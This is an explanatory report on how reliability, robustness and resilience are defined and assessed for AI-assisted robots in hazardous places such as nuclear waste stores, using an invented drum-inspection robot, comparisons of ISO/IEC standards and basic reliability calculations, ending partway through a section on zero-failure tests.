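# Reliability, robustness and resilience of AI-assisted robots in hazardous environments: definitions and assessment

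## Robots in hazardous places and what AI does in them

AI-assisted robots inspect, measure, take samples and clean up in places that would injure or kill a person. Some roll or walk, others fly or swim, and some are mechanical arms fixed in place. All of them run some software that engineers trained on data instead of writing by hand. The people who build and buy these robots assess their reliability, robustness and resilience, and on a nuclear site they must also satisfy a regulator.

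### The places

*An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) lists the dangers that lead people to send robots: radiation, chemicals, fire, explosion, strong currents, bad weather, pressure, heat and lack of air. Places with these dangers include nuclear waste stores and gloveboxes (sealed boxes in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves), underground mines, burning or half-collapsed buildings, oil platforms, offshore wind turbines, the deep sea and space, which people get into rarely, slowly or not at all.

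Sensors work badly in most hazardous environments. Gloveboxes have small viewing hatches and clouded surfaces, and *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) notes that adding cameras does not solve this problem. The Engineer's *Sellafield monitors nuclear waste with NPL technique* describes waste stores that are dark and lack the usual communication channels. The case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) include a mine-inspection drone that flies without satellite positioning and an underwater vehicle that follows pipes by sonar through currents its designers only partly know.

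The effect of radiation on a robot depends on the dose. According to Ingenia's *The robots hard at work in the UK's most radioactive places*, early robots failed inside the melted-down reactors at Fukushima because their designers had not planned for such high levels of radiation. But Dave Megson-Smith of the University of Bristol has watched robots work without trouble in places where a person should not spend ten minutes. Radiation can still degrade the signal from sensors that are not adequately hardened. The navigation software then has to work from a fuzzy picture, which Megson-Smith compares to an old television with bad reception.

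Training data are scarce too. *Self-supervised cross-modality learning for uncertainty-aware object detection and recognition* (2024) reports that the UK has an estimated 4.9 million tonnes of legacy nuclear waste, much of it decades old and often lying in random heaps, and that large labelled image sets are typically unavailable for such industrial problems. The contents of a waste canister stay unknown until someone opens it, as Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin explain, so nobody can photograph them in advance.

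Designers also have to plan how to get the robot back. Nick Sykes, who directs the UK Atomic Energy Authority's remote-handling centre, suggests in Ingenia that they might fit twice as many motors as the job needs, or tie a rope to the robot and drag it out. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) notes that robots tend to break down under high radiation and may then block the way for later missions. A robot that comes out may carry contamination with it, so engineers at Chornobyl put rubber socks on a four-legged robot and threw the socks away afterwards.

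ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the international safety standard for industrial robot cells (ISO 10218-2), is of limited help for robots in hazardous places. It excludes underwater and space uses altogether. It also does not cover the hazards of underground, nuclear and potentially explosive settings, or those that arise when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

### From sensing to action

A mobile robot's sensors produce camera images, radiation counts, and distances from a lidar, which times reflected laser light. Localisation software uses some of these readings to continually update an estimate of the robot's position, typically by matching the lidar distances to a map and counting wheel turns. A planner picks a route to the goal, and a controller converts the route into motor commands. As the robot moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

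Errors in one step affect the steps that follow. If the position estimate is off by half a metre, even a planner that works correctly will produce a route through the wrong place.

A learned component is a part of this software whose behaviour came from training data, such as a neural network that outlines rust patches in a photograph. Its training distribution is the mix of conditions its training examples came from. If a rust detector was trained on photographs of drums under bright ceiling lights, good results on such photographs are weak evidence of how well it will work by torchlight.

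In many inspection robots, the learned components process sensor data. *SAFARI* (2026) describes a legged robot that inspected, among other sites, a yard with three large tanks and a partly collapsed building. A computer in its payload handled depth images and object segmentation (working out which pixels belong to which object), while two processors on the robot controlled walking and navigation and estimated the robot's state. The underwater vehicle in Farrell and colleagues' collection likewise uses neural networks to label sonar images. *Enhancing Nuclear Material Storage* reports networks that find dents and corrosion on nuclear storage containers about as well as the same kind of network finds everyday objects in a standard photo collection. However, some of the container images were simulated, and simulated drums may lack the stains and shadows of real ones.

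Learned components can also take over planning or control. Vision-language-action models take over the most. In these models, a single network turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements, so engineers have few intermediate results to check. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between rule-based and learned software as a compromise, because rule-based software is often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned software usually scales better to complicated tasks.

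Testing such a chain in simulation can miss problems that appear on real hardware. In another of their case studies, a robotic arm had to find a grasping point on a piece of space debris, grip it and draw it in without a collision. Engineers wrote 20 requirements and checked them in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the real hardware.

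### Who is driving

Learning and autonomy are different things. A robot can carry a learned detector and still have a person at the joystick.

Fisher and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from direct human control to full autonomy. Under direct control, a person works the tool by hand and is exposed to the danger. Under remote control, the operator sits elsewhere and steers by camera. At JET, a fusion experiment in Oxfordshire, a team of five remotely operated a two-armed machine, with controls that let the operator feel the forces on the arms. Under supervised autonomy, an operator might mark part of an oil platform for inspection and let the drone's software do the flying. Under full autonomy, the software makes all the key decisions. Fisher and colleagues argue that safety improves sharply once the person leaves the danger area, but that effectiveness drops under remote control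 and recovers only as the software takes on more of the work. They concede that these views are often anecdotal. They add that full autonomy requires much stronger verification of the software because there is no human to fall back on.

A field exercise in Germany gives some support to the point about remote control, though it had only three trainees. Chiou and colleagues trained with KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency-response company, whose robots at the time were all remote-controlled and had no AI. The trainees had to drive a robot through a closed door, pick up a battery-sized object that stood in for a radioactive source, and put it in a shielded container. This took about 65 minutes on average. Two trainees needed guidance from a colleague standing near the robot, where nobody could have stood in a real accident. The researchers attribute the difficulties mainly to the operator's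 mental load, and recommend letting control shift between person and software as the task requires.

Much current work is still close to remote control, as at Sellafield, the large nuclear clean-up site in north-west England. The site has more than 700 gloveboxes, and Sellafield Ltd's *Nuclear gloveboxes* dates the first active use of a retrofitted robotic arm in one of them to November 2024. Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO* (July 2025) reports that the team had put the system into two gloveboxes and completed a series of precise tasks without breaching containment. Human operators controlled the arm from a distance. *Sellafield pioneers safer smarter flat pack approach* (2026) adds that a team there has since shown it can cut up contaminated gloveboxes remotely, using robotics and lasers.

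Four-legged robots at Sellafield had a three-day trial in 2021 and have since done inspection rounds in a highly radioactive area. In 2025 an operator controlled one from outside the site boundary. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* announces a move from trials to routine use.

The plans for AI at Fukushima are more ambitious but have not yet been carried out. Ida (2026), in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*, reported for Nikkei in August that the Japanese government and the plant's owner, TEPCO, would launch a consortium to pursue them. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, relays more details from Nikkei. The candidates are drones to survey the buildings, robots to gather data, and arms to cut and remove pipes, all controlled by AI. The economy ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen for related work, and TEPCO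 plans to start removing debris in bulk from reactor No. 3 in fiscal 2037.

The three damaged reactors at Fukushima hold 880 tons of debris. TEPCO has removed about 0.9 grams so far, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). On 2 October the company put a robotic arm with several cameras into reactor No. 2 to collect 3D data and cut away obstructing rails and cables with water jets. It expects the work to take about half a year.

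### An invented robot in a drum store

The robot in this example, and every number given for it, is invented to make the measurements concrete. A small wheeled robot makes rounds of a store that holds 200 drums of radioactive waste in four aisles. Its hand-coded localisation software uses lidar and wheel counts, and a learned detector marks rust, dents and leaks in its camera images. Each round takes about an hour and should end at the charging dock with a picture of every drum and a list of the suspect ones.

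The store has three conditions: clear air with the lamps on, dusty air, and near-darkness. Dust scatters both laser light and lamplight, so it can degrade data from both the lidar and the camera. Darkness degrades the camera's images but barely affects the lidar, which supplies its own light.

Mobile robots have been designed or used to inspect radioactive material and its containers. *Remote radioactive waste drum inspection with an autonomous mobile robot* describes an early design from the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina for a self-guided robot that would photograph drums in narrow aisles for later analysis. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) uses a commercial four-wheel-drive robot with lidar for regular inspections of a space containing radioactive material. *Development of a Mobile Robotic System and Communication Framework* combines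 a mobile robot with a learned model that outlines damage on nuclear storage containers.

### Faults, failures and safety

Engineers distinguish the cause of a problem from its effects, and most use the vocabulary that *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error, such as a worn wheel sensor that skips counts on the drum-store robot. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, such as a position estimate that has drifted half a metre. A failure is the event in which the service departs from correct service, as when the robot files a photograph of drum 57 under drum 58. Many errors never cause a failure, for example because the lidar corrects the position estimate before the camera takes its next picture.

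Learned components fit this vocabulary a little awkwardly. Suppose the developers trained the rust detector without any dim photographs. That gap is a fault that lies dormant until the lamps go out and the detector starts classifying rusty drums as sound. No part has broken, and the software runs as its developers built it. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such a case, since under their definition a service also fails when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

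*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", using the wording of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. A heavy robot moving beside a corroded drum is a hazard. A safe state is a condition in which the robot poses no unacceptable risk, such as standing at its dock with the brakes on. Which states are safe depends on the place. A drone in a mine cannot switch off its motors in mid-air, so the engineers in Farrell and colleagues' case study had it retrace its path and land after a loss of signal. A wheeled robot can stop anywhere, but if it stops permanently in the only aisle, it blocks access to the drums behind it.

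ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, which is too narrow for AI-assisted robots in hazardous environments. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a counterexample. The landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut the engines down too early. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software had both performed correctly.

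Reliability and safety are therefore separate properties. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. She gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product but is unsafe because it releases toxic material into the surroundings. Similarly, a robot in the drum store would be reliable but unsafe if it finished every round on time but scraped a drum on the way.

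Conversely, a robot that never moves is safe in that it causes no collisions or spills, but it is wholly unreliable because it completes no inspection rounds. In a waste store, even relying on this robot may be unsafe, since a leak may go unnoticed if no person or other machine takes over the inspection. A milder conflict between safety and reliability arises when a working robot must either retreat to a safe state or continue the job at greater risk. For example, if engineers set the drum-store robot to stop at the first doubtful sensor reading, it will have fewer collisions but finish fewer rounds.

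The definition also limits reliability to performance "under given conditions". Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. We would not say that the brakes had failed, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. Similarly, if the specification of the drum-store robot covers only clear air, a collision in thick dust does not change the robot's reliability figure, even if it damages the drum.

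## What the three words mean and which one contains the others

Reliability, robustness and resilience all describe how well a robot keeps working, but engineers often differ in how they use the words and disagree about which one covers the others. One subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC has put reliability under robustness in one draft and reversed the order in another. The order matters in a contract or safety requirement because it changes what the supplier has to test.

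### Three definitions

By Leveson's definition, a robot's reliability is the probability that it performs its intended function for a stated time or mission under stated conditions. Software quality standards use similar wording. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, a reliable product "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time". A reliability figure therefore means little without the time and conditions it covers. "98% reliable" could refer to one-hour rounds in clear air or to whole years in a dusty store, and few robots that achieve the first would also achieve the second.

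Robustness is the degree to which performance holds up when inputs, surroundings or components depart from nominal (what the designers planned for as normal). In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) trace the most common wording to a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI vocabulary, which defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". ISO/IEC 25059, which covers the quality of AI systems, replaces "ability" with "degree", and Wang and colleagues read the change as a call for a measurable level of robustness. Later texts of 25059 also replace "performance" with "functional correctness". Software engineers typically use "performance" for speed, as arc42 points out, but a rust detector that stays fast in dust is useless if it misses the rust.

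More general definitions of robustness differ in how strict they are. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, from an online handbook of systems engineering, lists one that requires a system to withstand outside demands without any degradation and another that requires it only to resist degradation. If dust makes the detector miss one extra drum in a hundred, the robot fails the strict definition but does well under the milder one. Wang and colleagues find that AI research on robustness mostly deals with abnormal input data, such as noisy or distorted images. A robot also has wheels, motors and a battery, so good results on distorted images cover only part of its robustness.

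Resilience is the ability to recover acceptable performance, or to adapt to a new way of working, after a disruption has degraded performance. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), the draft of the resilience standard ISO/IEC 9837, defines resilience more broadly as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity". Adversity is anything that can degrade the capability, and the draft divides resilience into avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), the edition published in June, keeps these three parts.

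According to two notes in the draft, what a system must be able to do under adversity can differ from what it must do normally, and recovery can be partial. A drum-store robot in thick dust might therefore count as resilient even if it only gets itself back to the dock.

### One dust event in the drum store

Suppose a ventilation fault stirs up dust in the third aisle of the drum store during the robot's round. The robot finished 98 of 100 earlier one-hour rounds in clear air (the numbers are again invented), so its estimated reliability under those conditions is 98%. The dusty round belongs in the same count only if the specification covers dust.

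At first the dust is thin. The detector finds 84 of every 100 rusty drums, down from 90 in clear air, and the lidar readings still match the map. The robot has kept most of its performance, so it is fairly robust to thin dust.

Then the dust thickens. The lidar starts to measure distances to dust instead of walls, and the position estimate jumps by two metres. The robot stops, having reached the limit of its robustness. After four minutes it reverses slowly, using only wheel counts to estimate its position, until the lidar readings match the map again at the end of the aisle. It inspects the fourth aisle, waits for the dust to settle and goes back for the drums it missed. It docks 25 minutes late with all 200 pictures. The recovery and the change of route are evidence of resilience.

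If the robot had stayed in the aisle until someone dragged it out by a rope, the system of robot and crew would have recovered, but the robot alone would not have. The draft of ISO/IEC 9837 allows for this wider view, since it includes people among its techniques for resilience and notes that a system's resilience often depends on the other systems that support and repair it. An assessor therefore has to decide what the system includes before measuring how well it recovers.

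### Severity or surprise

People often distinguish the three words by the kind of condition, using reliability for stated conditions, robustness for changed conditions and resilience for major disruptions. This fits the dust event, where the conditions are clear air, thin dust and thick dust. However, the border between a changed condition and a major disruption is vague, because dust that blinds a lidar may hardly affect a robot that navigates by radar. The effect on the robot is therefore a better criterion than the amount of dust. Robustness concerns performance that drops but stays acceptable, and resilience concerns recovery after performance has fallen below an acceptable level.

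*Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a paper on teams of robots, separates robustness from resilience by what the designers expected. A robust team withstands bounded disturbances of a kind its designers have modelled, without changing its structure. A resilient team can also overcome disturbances that nobody modelled, usually by reorganising itself or adapting. For example, the designers of the drum-store robot might model dust up to a certain density and program the localisation software to discard stray readings. The robot is robust if it gets through dust of that density. It needs resilience if soot from an electrical fire, which nobody had considered, coats the lens.

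This split reflects what designers can and cannot prepare for, but it is hard for an assessor to apply. Two identical robots in identical dust would be classified differently if one design team had modelled the dust and the other had overlooked it, so the assessor would need the design records as well as the test results. The two halves of the definition can also conflict. If engineers foresaw thick dust and programmed the robot to switch from lidar to wheel counts, the fact that they anticipated the disturbance suggests robustness, but the fact that the robot reconfigures itself suggests resilience.

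Fraunhofer IKS's *Understanding resilience* (2022), an article from a German research institute for cognitive systems, makes another distinction, based on where the problem arises. Reliability tends to concern problems inside the system, such as faulty components, and resilience concerns changes outside it. This distinction is less clear for learned components. If the detector trained without dim photographs fails in the dark, the cause is partly the darkness outside the robot and partly the gap in the training data, which is inside it.

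### Robustness as the covering term

If robustness means keeping up performance in "any circumstances", it includes both reliability and resilience. Reliability is the part that concerns ordinary conditions, such as clear air, and resilience is the part that concerns disruptions, such as when a robot has just lost its position.

Wang and colleagues find this ordering in ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthy AI, and in the 2021 draft of ISO/IEC 22989. In the 2020 report, robustness includes resilience, reliability and possibly other properties, all related to whether the system operates as its developers intended. This ordering suits people who work on learned components, because these components are typically weak where the conditions of use don't match the training data. Zhang and colleagues, in a review of machine-learning testing that Wang and colleagues discuss, go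 further and treat robustness and resilience as the same thing.

Robustness requires a robot to "maintain" its performance, so it includes resilience only if the assessor measures performance over a period long enough to include the recovery. A robot that stands still for four minutes has not maintained its performance during that time, however well it recovers afterwards. The robot in the dust event failed when assessed minute by minute, but over the whole round it delivered all 200 pictures and its only fault was being late.

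The published vocabulary standard supports this ordering less visibly than the draft did. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the published edition of 22989, has separate clauses for robustness, reliability and resilience at the same level under trustworthiness. Its introduction also names them as separate properties for comparing AI products. A report on assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2021) likewise lists robustness, resiliency and reliability side by side as desirable properties. One of the three properties could still contain the other two, but the layout doesn't suggest it.

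### Reliability as the covering term

ISO/IEC 25059 reverses this order, placing robustness under reliability. It sets out a quality model, a tree of characteristics that developers and buyers can use as a checklist. In CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), the European text of the draft second edition, the reliability branch contains faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. The committee added robustness for AI and took the other four from the general software model.

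Wang and colleagues find it reasonable to place robustness within reliability because the functions of an AI system are hard to specify. Engineers can check a conventional program against its specification, but nobody can write down what every rusty drum looks like, so engineers have to rely partly on evidence that the detector works on unusual drums. Robustness is also one of several things a reliable robot needs because an operator buys the robot to do a job, and the job goes undone whether a motor burns out or dust makes the detector fail.

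Resilience has no entry in this tree. Recoverability is listed under reliability, adaptability under flexibility, and failing safe under safety. The ISO/IEC draft of 9837 identifies these entries as related to resilience, along with several under security and maintainability. A buyer who works through the 25059 checklist will therefore cover most aspects of resilience, but on different branches that different teams may handle.

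ISO/IEC 25059 has kept robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability through publication and revision. Wang and colleagues reported this classification from a 2022 draft, and ISO/IEC (2023) confirms it for the published edition in the introduction to a later standard on neural networks. European standards bodies adopted that edition without modification in August 2024, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024). Voting on the draft second edition closed in March 2026. The main changes listed in that draft include a new model for AI services and a new entry for environmental sustainability, but robustness remains under reliability.

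The tree places robustness under reliability, yet robustness seems to be defined more broadly, since it covers any circumstances and reliability covers only specified conditions. One way to resolve this is to treat "reliability" in the tree as only a branch label. Another is to widen the specified conditions. If the specification for the drum-store robot says that it must work in dust up to a given density, then good performance in that dust is part of its reliability by definition.

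### Resilience as the covering term

*Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (Alexis, 2020) describes a resilient robot as one with robustness, redundancy and resourcefulness. Kostas Alexis took this division from risk analysis and developed his scheme while working with robots in places including underground mines and nuclear facilities. Robustness is the ability to absorb and withstand disturbances, and it "incorporates the concept of reliability". Redundancy is spare capacity and back-up systems, and resourcefulness is the ability to adapt to changes and crises. A second lidar would give the drum-store robot redundancy, and inspecting the fourth aisle while dust settles in the third is a modest example of resourcefulness.

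The argument for this ordering is strongest where nobody can list the dangers in advance. Alexis expects robots to become less able to predict their surroundings as they take on critical work in more difficult environments. He therefore considers it essential that a robot recognise when it cannot handle or survive a situation, and change or suspend its mission. Withstanding disturbances is then only one way for a robot to cope with danger. But his paper is a short piece intended to open a debate, and it has no tests or measurements to show that the three parts belong together.

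The draft of ISO/IEC 9837 also places robustness below resilience, as one of 14 "means objectives" that include anticipation, graceful degradation and damage control. Below these the draft lists 44 techniques, including redundancy and the safe state. Reliability is in neither list. The draft describes it as a quality that shares characteristics with resilience and disclaims any hierarchy between the two. The draft therefore matches Alexis on robustness but not on reliability.

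The meaning of resilience has broadened over time. According to the draft, it classically meant rebounding from a disruption, later came to include withstanding stress, and now also includes avoiding adversity altogether. The term has also become much more popular. Prorok and colleagues counted about 150 papers on resilience in one engineering database for 2000 and more than 2,200 for 2021, a fifteenfold rise, while papers on robustness roughly tripled.

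The draft defines resilience so broadly that a system can achieve it by meeting just one of three objectives: avoiding, withstanding or recovering from adversity. A robot that turns back from every dusty aisle could count as resilient because it avoids the adversity, even though it photographs none of the drums there. Only the words "required capability" in the definition rule this out, and only if the buyer has written down which capability the robot must keep.

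The safety researcher David Woods objects to the broad meaning for another reason. He thinks resilience should be kept apart from robustness, which for him covers only challenges that someone anticipated. Many people call robustness resilience, and this is one of four senses of the word that Woods separates. The others are rebounding from a disruption; graceful extensibility, the ability to develop new capabilities when a surprise exceeds the existing ones; and sustained adaptability, the ability to keep adapting to surprises over long periods.

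His field, resilience engineering, mostly studies how people cope with surprises in places such as cockpits, hospitals and power plants. A robot on its own may have little extensibility or adaptability in his sense. In the drum store, engineers would supply most of it by retraining the detector on dusty photographs after the event.

### Dependability as the covering term

Some engineers use a fourth term, dependability, for the broadest concept. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, whose vocabulary of faults and failures is standard in the field, define it as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) applies their scheme to robots that must work alone for long periods, and lists the attributes of dependability as availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability.

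As Fraunhofer IKS recounts, Jean-Claude Laprie defined resilience as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes", including changes that nobody foresaw or could foresee. This definition requires all the attributes of dependability to survive the change, rather than adding resilience as a sixth. If the drum-store robot gets out of the dust quickly but scrapes a drum on the way, it has recovered its performance but failed to stay safe, so it is not resilient in Laprie's sense. Robustness and reliability, at least as the AI standards define them, lack this requirement, which makes them weaker covering terms.

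But "dependability" also has competing definitions. The ISO/IEC draft of 9837 takes its definition from the IEC's dependability standards, where the word covers availability, reliability, recoverability, maintainability and maintenance support, but not safety or integrity. A buyer who uses the definition from Avižienis and colleagues could ask for a dependable robot and receive evidence about uptime and repairs from a supplier who works to the IEC standards.

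The draft also claims that all resilient systems can count as dependable, but that not all dependable systems are resilient. The second claim is easy to accept, since a robot may work for years in clear air and fail the first time it encounters dust. The first holds only if adversity includes ordinary wear. Otherwise, a robot that recovers from every dust cloud but burns out a motor every third round would count as resilient, though it is hardly dependable. Internal faults do count as adversity in the draft, so this robot is presumably not resilient under the draft's definition.

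### What a supplier has to test

Suppose a contract for the drum-store robot includes the sentence "The robot shall be robust to airborne dust." What the supplier must demonstrate depends on which scheme the two parties have in mind.

| Scheme | What "robust to dust" covers | Word that would bring in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 and the 2021 draft of 22989, as Wang and colleagues report them | Performance in dust, reliability and resilience | Robustness |
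| ISO/IEC 25059 | Correct results in dust | Reliability, which includes recoverability |
| Draft of ISO/IEC 9837 | Correct functioning in dust | Resilience, if the buyer specifies recovery |
| Alexis | Reliability, and absorbing and withstanding dust | Resilience, through resourcefulness |
| Prorok and colleagues | Getting through dust of a modelled kind without reconfiguring | Resilience |

TR 24028 would require the supplier to blind the lidar until the robot loses its position and then show that the robot recovers, whereas 25059 would only require the supplier to blow dust into the aisle and count how many rusty drums the detector finds.

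The difference could decide which robot the store buys. One robot might find nearly all the rusty drums in dust but stop for good in the middle of the aisle if it loses its position. Another might miss a third of them but always find its way out. The first robot would score higher on a test of detection alone, but a recovery test would show that it can block the aisle.

The parties can avoid the dispute by writing the tests into the contract. For example, the contract could state how many rusty drums the detector must find at a given dust density. It could also state how many minutes the robot has, after losing its position, to resume its round or reach the dock without touching a drum. The requirement would then mean the same thing under every scheme in the table.

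### Whether the orderings really conflict

The orderings differ mostly in wording. The drum-store robot finished 98 of 100 rounds in clear air, found 84 of 100 rusty drums in thin dust, and ended one round 25 minutes late after its lidar failed. Placing robustness above or below reliability changes only the heading these results go under. Much of the relationship between robustness, resilience and reliability may therefore be a matter of convention, with nothing further to discover, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it is "still not fully understood". ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary of related terms, keeps several definitions of some characteristics for different domains.

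Reliability needs its own test even if robustness is defined to include it, because a high robustness score does not guarantee reliability. Wang and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues measure robustness as the difference between a system's correctness with and without a disturbance. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 rusty drums in clear air and 59 in dust. It is very robust by this measure, because it finds only one fewer drum in dust, but it misses 40 drums even in clear air.

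More robustness may also fail to bring more resilience. Prorok and colleagues cite work by John Doyle and others, who argue that any attempt to maximise robustness leads to fragility elsewhere. In their simplest example, a linear system with a feedback loop, reducing the error in one range of frequencies increases it in another. Whether anything so strict holds for a robot with learned components is an open question, but similar trade-offs are easy to imagine. For example, a filter that discards lidar readings from dust might also discard readings from a thin rail. If such trade-offs are common, it is misleading to count every gain in robustness as a gain in resilience.

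Definitions also differ on whether robustness covers unexpected disturbances. Alexis defines it as withstanding disturbances "in unpredictable situations", whereas Prorok and colleagues and Woods confine it to disturbances that someone anticipated. This affects how much a test can prove. If a supplier has run the robot through the expected range of dust, the trials are good evidence of robustness as Prorok and colleagues define it, but only a start under Alexis's definition, because the conditions were anticipated.

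### One criterion for robots

An umbrella criterion is a single requirement or score that an assessor uses to judge reliability, robustness and resilience together. Among the schemes for robots, Alexis's definitions come closest to this, since a resilient robot must be robust and robustness includes reliability. But the scheme sets no level that a robot has to reach. According to Wang and colleagues, SAE J2958, an American standard for unmanned ground vehicles, covers robustness, fault tolerance and reliability in harsh and hostile environments, so fault tolerance takes the place that resilience has elsewhere.

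*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, has a combined heading, "Robust & Safe Operation", for the first of its five groups of principles. But its list of individual concerns separates the parts, placing reliability with response time, recovery with failing safe, and changes in the data distribution under adaptability.

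A European robotics roadmap that Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner describe has something closer to a scale. It grades robots on eight levels of dependability:

- 0: no dependability
- 1: mean failure dependability
- 2: fails safe
- 3: failure recovery
- 4: graceful degradation
- 5: task dependability
- 6: mission dependability
- 7: predictive dependability

A ladder like this gives a buyer a single grade to ask for, and it explicitly includes recovery. It also depends on the abilities coming in a fixed order, and the drum-store robot could easily be an exception. If its detector's performance declined gradually as the dust thickened, but the robot could not restart after a stop, it would have some of level 4 and none of level 3. A single grade would hide this unless the assessor also reported the results for each level.

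## Measuring reliability from tests and time in the field

The drum-store robot's 98% reliability is an estimate from 100 one-hour rounds in clear air. The estimate may be too high by chance, and it may not hold for longer jobs, an older robot or dustier air. Engineers have standard methods for checking these possibilities, but most predate learned software and need some care when applied to robots that use it.

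### Failure rate and mean time between failures

The reliability function R(t) gives the probability that a robot works without failure up to time t. It starts at 1 and falls over time. The failure rate measures how fast it falls, as the fraction of robots still working at time t that fail per hour. The American standards body ASTM, in its *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), defines the mean time between failures (MTBF) as the average time to failure of a repairable item.

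The robot's 100 rounds took about 100 hours and included two failures. Its MTBF is therefore about 50 hours and its failure rate about 0.02 per hour. If the rate is constant, reliability follows a simple formula:

R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

If a robot fails at a constant rate, with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 50 hours, its chance of finishing without a failure is 98% for a one-hour round, 85% for an eight-hour shift and 37% for a 50-hour job. An MTBF of 50 hours therefore doesn't promise 50 trouble-free hours, though people sometimes read it that way. According to NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, the median time to failure under a constant rate is 0.693 times the mean, so half of these robots would fail within about 35 hours.

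The formula gives an old robot the same failure rate as a new one, which is realistic for only part of a robot's life. ASTM describes three phases, known together as the "bathtub curve". At first the failure rate falls, as units with bad parts or poor assembly drop out. It then stays roughly constant while failures come from random events such as shocks and power spikes. Finally it rises as parts wear out. ASTM calls the curve highly idealised, and not every product goes through all three phases.

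Suppose the robot's drive belts all last between 900 and 1,100 hours, with a mean of 1,000. The constant-rate formula predicts that 39% of belts will break in the first 500 hours and 30% will survive 1,200 hours, but no belt will do either. For such parts, engineers use distributions with an extra parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall over time, such as the Weibull distribution. NIST suggests a cruder method of splitting the robot's life into weeks or months and giving each its own constant rate.

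A learned detector's failures depend on the images it receives rather than on wear, so its failure rate may jump when the lamps go out and drop again when someone replaces them. An MTBF averaged over bright and dark months doesn't accurately describe either condition. The formula also has only two states, working and failed, so engineers use Markov models, which allow more states, for a robot that can keep operating in a degraded state.

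### Radiation dose as the clock

The t in R(t) can be hours, but ASTM also allows cycles of use, and the car industry often uses mileage. ASTM lists radiation among the stresses that wear parts out. In a radioactive area, the natural measure of t for the electronics is the accumulated dose, which is the dose rate multiplied by the time spent at that rate, summed over the whole mission. A robot parked for a week in a clean corridor accumulates almost no dose, but ten minutes beside a strong source could use up much of its life.

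The robot's path therefore matters as much as its working hours. Son, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments*, model gamma radiation as falling with the square of the distance from the source, and further if there is material in between. Without shielding, moving from one metre to 25 centimetres from the source multiplies the robot's dose rate by 16. Many methods for finding a source steer the robot towards it, but Son and colleagues developed theirs to work from readings along any path, partly to limit this exposure.

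Barry Lennox, who develops robots for nuclear sites, says in Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025) that electric systems typically withstood about 50 sieverts in his team's tests. That is 2,500 times the annual limit for a UK nuclear worker, which is 20 millisieverts. (The sievert measures harm to people, and engineers usually state doses to electronics in grays, but for gamma rays the two numbers are the same.) Such a system would last about 500 hours at 0.1 sieverts per hour and about five hours at 10 sieverts per hour.

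Lennox adds that the figure varies with the device and with when and where it was made. Planners therefore cannot treat a typical tolerance as a safe limit. If half of all units fail before 50 sieverts, a robot sent on a 50-sievert mission has a 50% chance of getting stuck there. A buyer who wants 95% of robots to come back needs to know the spread of tolerances, ideally from irradiating several units of the same batch until they fail.

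Dose also does not account for failures caused by a single particle, which can upset a circuit, for example by flipping a bit in memory, without contributing much to long-term damage. NIST gives cosmic-ray arrivals as an example of a constant-rate process, and the constant-rate formula applies to any failures they trigger. The same radiation can therefore cause both random failures, which are measured against time, and wear, which is measured against dose.

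### Tests without a failure

A common way to demonstrate reliability is to run a fixed number of missions and accept the robot only if it completes them all. If the robot's true reliability is R per mission and the missions are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A robot with 95% reliability has a 60% chance of completing all ten missions in a ten-mission test, so ten successes are weak evidence that a robot is more than 95% reliable.

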